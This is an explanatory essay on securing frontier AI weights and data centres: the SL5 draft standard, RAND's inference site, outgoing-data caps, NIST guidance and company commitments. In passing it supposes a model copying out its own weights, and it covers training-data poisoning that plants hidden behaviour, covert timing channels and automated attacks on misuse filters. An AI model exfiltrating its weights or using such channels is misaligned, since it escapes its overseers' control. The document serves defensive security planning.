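The SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025, brings together security engineers from AI companies, data-centre operators and government specialists. Its draft standard, by Thiergart and colleagues, is meant to let AI companies reach SL5, RAND's highest security level, by 2028 or 2029. The draft adds requirements to SP 800-53, NIST's general catalogue of security controls, and so far covers only measures with long lead times. A company that prepared early could switch to SL5 within six months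 of deciding to. The standard is intended mainly for developers close to fully automating their own research.

Under the design, every machine with a network path to protected information has to be in a Red Zone, an enclosure within the building that follows the construction rules US intelligence agencies use for rooms that hold secrets. Its walls, floor and ceiling form a continuous barrier, shielding keeps radio emissions in, and nobody may bring a wireless device inside. The rest of the building can be a Black Zone, which has no network path to protected information.

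The machines in the Red Zones form an air-gapped network, with no connection to the internet or other outside networks. The network can span several sites, including an office in San Francisco, over encrypted lines. Each line passes through two encryption devices from different manufacturers, so a flaw in one product doesn't expose the traffic.

The weights stay in Weight Enclaves, smaller isolated networks within this one. Training, inference and any research that reads the weights directly happen there, on racks shielded to cut the power of radio signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion. Only tested and signed code may run in an enclave, and researchers can't write and run code there interactively. Experiments designed by a model run outside the enclave, in confined environments with few privileges. This is how the draft handles AI researchers' constant need to run new code.

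Staff fall into five sensitivity levels. Only people at the top level may enter a Red Zone without an escort, and at least two of them must be present at all times. One of them must also take part in approving any operation on the weights. The company rescreens them every 13 months.

Accelerators need a protection that ordinary code signing would not provide, because an attacker who controls the host could run operations that the owner has approved individually in an order that leaks the weights. Thiergart and colleagues suggest either having the accelerator's firmware accept only approved sequences, or fusing the operations into larger units and verifying that these leak nothing, alone or in combination.

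An air-gapped network still has to take in training data, which can carry attacks such as text that plants a hidden behaviour in the model. Under the draft, all outside data therefore stays in a physically separate staging area until it passes automated screening, and people review what the screening flags. The draft acknowledges that the best available detectors are not good enough against sophisticated attackers.

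That is one of the three open questions Thiergart and colleagues consider most important. Another is whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without government help. The third is whether any encryption devices can protect a long-distance line from the most capable states. If they can't, training one model across several sites may be impossible. An appendix lists other questions, including whether suitable accelerators will be available in time, whether a company can meaningfully certify its own building, and how far privacy laws in California and Illinois allow it to monitor employees.

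A company that met every requirement in the draft might still fall short of SL5, because spies could use any of the gaps behind the three main questions. For now, the draft is more useful as a list of what to order early than as evidence that anyone can reach SL5.

### RAND's inference data centre

RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* (2026) avoids some of these problems by limiting the site to running finished models for users. Because the site never trains models, it needs neither a steady supply of training data nor a way for researchers to try out new code.

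RAND divides the site into strictly separate partitions, so that an intruder who takes over the one that receives questions doesn't automatically reach the one that holds the weights. Data diodes, the one-way links that some plants use to send out sensor readings, carry data between partitions. Questions must go in and answers must come out, so the site needs diodes in both directions, and a thief could try to send the weights out with the answers. Security therefore depends heavily on the protocols, the rules for what may cross between partitions, which RAND wants formally verified. Proofs work best for short, stable rules, and one here might be that each outgoing message contains one answer of at most 4,000 characters.

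The design resembles that of DARPA's helicopter, where partitions on a verified kernel contained the red team even when it started inside one of them. RAND concludes that owners can build these centres today with proven technologies. That is plausible for the components, but RAND also recommends starting detailed design and prototyping, so no red team has yet tested a complete site.

RAND accepts severe limits in return. The site has little connectivity, its software is fixed, and few people may enter. A model there probably couldn't search the web, and its owner couldn't replace it every few weeks as AI companies now do. RAND recommends the design for national security, emergency response and pilot projects, and doesn't expect it to suit most users.

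Comer and Young (2026), in *Roadmap to Secure Data Centers*, reached similar choices by listing the steps a data centre performs and cutting every one it could do without. Their design has custom equipment, fixed software, no networking, restricted deliveries, hardly any staff on site and no guarantee that the service will always be available. In their view, adding controls to a general-purpose data centre "has limited upside".

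A training cluster would be hard to run with hardly any staff on site. Guo and Tomlinson (2026), in *AI Data Center Security Analysis*, write that hardware in the largest AI data centres fails daily and sometimes hourly, and that one failed machine can halt a weeks-long training run. An inference site can leave a broken server switched off until the next scheduled visit, but a training cluster needs either spare machines that take over automatically or technicians who go in and out constantly.

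### A cap on outgoing data

Thiergart and colleagues also plan for the other defences failing unnoticed. They want hardware at the edge of each Weight Enclave to limit how many bits can leave per second. Even an intruder who controlled every server inside would still have to get the weights out through that rate-limited link.

A trillion-weight model takes up two terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Copying it out at 10 gigabits per second, an ordinary speed in a data centre, takes about 27 minutes. If outgoing traffic is capped at 1 megabit per second, it takes about 185 days. The cap works the same way whether a spy, an employee or the model itself is trying to copy the weights.

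The cap also slows down everyone else. One megabit per second is 125,000 bytes per second, or roughly 31,000 tokens if each token takes four bytes. If each conversation uses 50 tokens per second, the link can carry about 625 conversations at once. That might be enough for a research team, but not for a popular chatbot.

Owners can get more use out of a limited link by sending less data over it. Many models write out long reasoning before they answer, and Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing it before the answer leaves the enclave. If nine tokens in ten are reasoning, removing them lets the same link carry about 6,250 conversations. Researchers can also analyse data inside the enclave and send out only the results.

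Copying a model to another site is much harder to reconcile with a cap. The owner would have to send encrypted disks by courier. Training one model at several sites normally requires constantly exchanging updates. The draft's only suggestion, which it labels speculative, is a form of training that exchanges them once a day on physical media.

Thieves can send less too. Storing each weight in 4 bits instead of 16 makes the model somewhat worse but cuts the theft to about 46 days. Four such links instead of one would cut it to under 12. The cap also protects a model only in proportion to its size:

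| What leaves the enclave | Outgoing limit | Time needed |
|---|---|---:|
| 2 terabytes of weights | 10 gigabits per second | 27 minutes |
| 2 terabytes of weights | 1 megabit per second | 185 days |
| The same weights compressed to 0.5 terabytes | 1 megabit per second | 46 days |
| The same weights compressed to 0.5 terabytes | Four links of 1 megabit per second | 12 days |
| A smaller model of 100 gigabytes | 1 megabit per second | 9 days |
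| 100 kilobytes of source code | 1 megabit per second | Under 1 second |

Monitoring makes the cap much stronger. If a thief can use only a tenth of the link without standing out from normal traffic, the theft takes about five years instead of 185 days. But one forgotten 10-gigabit-per-second maintenance cable would cut that to 27 minutes, so the owner has to account for every physical path out.

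Information can leave a cluster in ways that don't look like data. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) deals with the related problem of how an outside inspector can be sure that a cluster's owner isn't secretly sending out the results of undeclared work. It describes a gateway device that removes signals hidden in the timing of messages, in the analogue properties of the connection and in the headers that network equipment reads.

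Timing signals would barely speed up the theft of a whole model, but they could quickly leak an encryption key. If a sender delays each message by one of two amounts, each message carries one extra bit. At 1,000 messages per second, that adds only 0.1% to the capacity of a 1-megabit-per-second link, but it is enough to leak a 256-bit key in about a quarter of a second. A thief who had already stolen one of the courier's encrypted disks could then use the key to decrypt it.

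No practical cap protects the ideas behind a model either. In *Security*, a talk on data centres and model weights, Thiergart (2025) called these algorithmic secrets much harder to secure because some are only a couple of lines of code. RAND covered them in a separate study, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues). A cap also does little to prevent imitation, since 31,000 tokens per second is about 2.7 billion a day, a lot of text for training a copycat model.

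### Standards and promises in late 2026

Most companies still work from standards written for other kinds of data centre. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Data Center Security Standards for AI* (2026) reviewed the most widely used ones and found that none was designed for AI training. The usual approach is to inspect traffic as it enters and leaves a data centre. But in a training cluster, most traffic runs between accelerators, at speeds that ordinary monitoring tools may be unable to handle, over a network with no points at which to inspect it. Existing standards also give too little guidance on protecting checkpoints. The foundation recommends keeping proven standards and adding an AI-specific layer, as the SL5 draft does.

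NIST has started on such guidance with Guo and Tomlinson's draft, SP 800-239, released in July 2026. It divides an AI data centre into zones for computing, storage, access and management, and describes the threats to each. It mentions capping the data rate through gateways only as an option for some high-security sites. The draft leaves out the site perimeter, the building, the controls for power and cooling, the supply chain and the staff, all of which NIST plans to cover in related work. The omitted areas include most of what an owner has to order years ahead, so the first guidance covers the parts that are easiest to change later.

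The NIST draft is voluntary, and the public could comment until 25 September. *A New Framework for AI Data Center Security* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley Rein, notes that earlier NIST publications became conditions of government contracts and says this one may too. More drafts are coming. The agenda for a workshop NIST (2026) held in July lists talks on a RAND standard for SL3, the SL5 draft, a framework from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and an adaptation of the intelligence agencies' building rules to AI data centres.

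Companies say little in public about how secure they are. In May 2025, Thiergart's informal guess was that most leading developers were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3, that a few might have begun on SL4, and that some were well below that. Her guess is now a year and a half old.

Anthropic has published the most detail. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) commits the company to maintaining or improving its current protections, called ASL-3. These are meant to stop most attackers who try to steal model weights, but Anthropic doesn't guarantee a specific level of effectiveness. The policy includes security "roughly in line with RAND SL4" only as a recommendation for the whole industry, for models that could automate research or replace the rare experts needed to develop new biological weapons. Anthropic writes that it can't commit to those recommendations unilaterally.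 GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that the company thinks it might fall behind if it alone met such demands, and that this would be bad for safety.

The evidence on other developers is older. Nevo found in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties, and that OpenAI named no concrete measures for comparable models. Both companies may have gone further since. None of these documents contains an unconditional promise to reach even SL4.

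Anthropic's plans go somewhat beyond its promises. In its safety roadmap, the company aims to complete most of a long list of improvements to its internal security by July 2027. In May 2026 it doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years. By October it had built a prototype of its main research systems under extreme security rules, including air-gapped operation, to measure how much the rules would reduce productivity. The prototype did not have matching physical security, but Anthropic planned to put some inference systems into isolated environments soon. This change is mildly encouraging, since the company is now preparing to use part of an approach it had expected to fail.

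### What takes years

| Step | Why it is slow | Where AI could help |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings | Shielding and continuous walls have to go in during construction | Design and checking of plans |
| Accelerators | Security features have to be in the design before manufacturing starts | Design and verification, but not production |
| Staff | Background checks, interviews and limits on what a private employer may ask | Sorting through records |
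| Supply chain | Few suppliers, many of them dependent on foreign factories | Inspection of designs and firmware |
| Software | Enormous codebases and few experts | Translation, proofs, testing and repair |

Accelerators may be the tightest constraint. Thiergart and colleagues warn that new chip features take years to develop and that buyers can't influence a design after it is finished. If a feature took three years to deliver, one requested in January 2027 would arrive in January 2030, after the target date. Developers that asked for features in 2025 could get them in time. Others may have to rely on today's confidential computing, even though its attestation has been broken, and on keeping attackers physically away from the machines.

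Staffing depends more on laws and people than on technology. Thiergart considers US government clearances too slow for the industry and notes that many of its technical staff, some in critical positions, are not US citizens. She also doubts that there is time to move the supply chain onshore, or that leading engineers would agree to move to data centres in the desert. Nevo wants employment law changed so that companies can screen staff more deeply, and cites the rules for nuclear power plants as a precedent.

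Software work can go much faster than it did a year ago. AI agents formalized 15,000 pages of group theory in 24 days, which suggests that proofs for a small gateway need not take years. Testing is speeding up too. In October, Anthropic reported that an automated system had matched or beaten the best human attack in all 24 comparisons, taking one to two days instead of weeks or months. The targets were filters against biological misuse rather than a cluster's defences, but the same approach could work wherever there is a clear test of whether an attack succeeded.

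Writing software faster doesn't open a secure site any sooner if construction takes longer than the software. Suppose construction takes 30 months and the software, written at the same time, takes 24. Cutting the software to three months doesn't change the opening date, but it gives the owner 27 months to have AI systems attack the software before anything valuable depends on it. The owner can also install much of it in existing clusters during that time.

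### Thirty months of better attackers

From December 2026 to the middle of 2029 is 30 months. If the length of the tasks that models can complete kept doubling every 4.7 months, as AISI estimates, it would grow about 83-fold in that time (2^(30/4.7)). At AISI's earlier estimate of eight months, it would grow about 13-fold. A model that can now complete tasks that take an expert 20 hours would, by mid-2029, complete tasks that take an expert most of a working year at the faster rate, or almost seven weeks of work at the slower rate.

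This doesn't imply 83 times as many break-ins, because a sound barrier doesn't weaken as the attacker improves. If the only way out of an enclave is a link that carries at most 1 megabit per second, copying out two terabytes takes at least 185 days, whatever the attacker's skill. A verified isolation layer also withstands better attackers, provided that its specification is right and the assumptions behind the proof hold.

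By contrast, a barrier with a hidden flaw can fail as models improve, even if the barrier itself doesn't change. Suppose a gateway contains a mistake that an expert would need 500 hours to find and exploit, and the best model can now complete tasks that would take an expert 20 hours. Models would have to handle tasks 25 times longer, which would take about 22 months at the faster rate and 37 at the slower one. The gateway would therefore fail around October 2028 or January 2030. Where there is no barrier, as with a password in a configuration file, today's models can already get in.

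The growth rate therefore mainly affects how long an owner has to find out that a barrier is unsound. This is a strong reason to test defences with the best available models before relying on them, and to test again whenever a better model appears. Nevo proposes that US intelligence agencies and the military attack important AI systems every quarter, using zero-days, physical intrusion and real insiders' credentials. These exercises would cover attack routes that a model running alone in a test network can't.

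Developers may also have the models most worth stealing before secure clusters are ready to hold them. Anthropic thinks it plausible that its systems could automate the work of large research teams as soon as early 2027, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. The Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce* says that, on the default path, AI research will probably be automated before anyone reaches SL5. If the companies are right, even a developer that meets the 2029 target will have kept such models in less secure clusters for a year or two.

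### A sprint, stages or a smaller target

Nevo, first author of RAND's 2024 study, wants the White House to coordinate a national effort over two to three years. In his essay for IFP, the think tank behind the Great Refactor, he argues that market forces alone won't make companies invest enough in security. The government would first fund small sites that run models but don't train them, then build full-scale SL5 facilities with industry, at a cost of tens of billions of dollars. The government would own the facilities and companies would help operate them, as at the national laboratories.

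The sprint is meant to give developers the option of using a secure site. Nobody would have to move a model there until the model became important enough, so building the site would not in itself slow research. Starting with small inference sites also makes sense because they are much easier to secure, and in an emergency a site like RAND's could hold a model that turned out to be dangerous after training. The cost looks manageable compared with the hundreds of billions a year that operators plan to spend on data centres. The schedule is harder to believe because it requires several agencies, chip makers and rival companies to agree on designs almost immediately.

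Others would raise the minimum gradually, starting with something like SL3 for every leading developer. RAND describes four models for enforcing such rules: legal standards for high-risk developers, a government programme that authorises developers for federal use, an industry body that certifies its members, and self-regulation with more government help. IAPS would also use federal purchasing rules to make companies report incidents. Purchasing rules are probably the quickest to introduce, but they don't bind a company that doesn't need government customers.

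The argument for securing clusters in stages is that partial protection now may prevent more theft than full protection later, since a site that opens in 2029 cannot undo a theft in 2027. To illustrate with invented monthly figures, a 2% chance of theft each month would mean about a 45% chance of at least one theft in the 30 months before a mid-2029 opening. If modest improvements halved the monthly risk immediately, that chance would fall to about 26%.

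If companies raise security in stages, they may build only for the current one. Thiergart and colleagues stress that nobody can add the slow measures at short notice, so a data centre designed for SL3 may never reach SL5. Owners can avoid this by ordering the shielding and accelerator features and setting aside space for guarded entrances now, then operating at a lower level until they need more.

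A narrower approach is to harden only the parts that handle the weights. The Weight Enclaves do much of this already, and it looks like the most efficient defense against theft, since a small enclave needs less verified code and fewer trusted people than a whole company. It protects much less against the theft of ideas, which researchers keep in code, in documents and in their heads. It also leaves gaps against sabotage, because someone who secretly corrupts the training data or research code outside the enclave can damage the next model without seeing its weights. Thiergart expects sabotage to become more attractive when rival states are close to automating AI research, because a setback of weeks or months might then be impossible to make up.

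The most practical objection to all of these plans is that companies won't accept the slowdown. If strict security made a developer's research 20% slower, the developer would lose 2.4 months a year against an equally good rival, and a three-month lead would be gone in 15 months. Thiergart, who wants SL5, says that keeping information in separate compartments, as government programmes do, would reduce the industry's productivity too much. Anthropic's refusal to promise SL4 unilaterally follows the same logic.

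A rule that binds every leading developer would remove much of this problem between companies in the same country, though not between countries. The size of the remaining problem depends on how much the security measures slow developers down, and there is little evidence on that. Comer and Young found it possible to balance security against users' needs, but they were planning a specialised site with fixed software, not a laboratory where hundreds of people change the code every day. Anthropic built its prototype largely to measure the effect on productivity and has not published a figure. A 5% slowdown would set a developer back about 18 days a year, which a government contract or cheaper electricity might make up for. A 40% slowdown would set it back almost five months a year, and it would probably accept that only under a law that also applied to its rivals.
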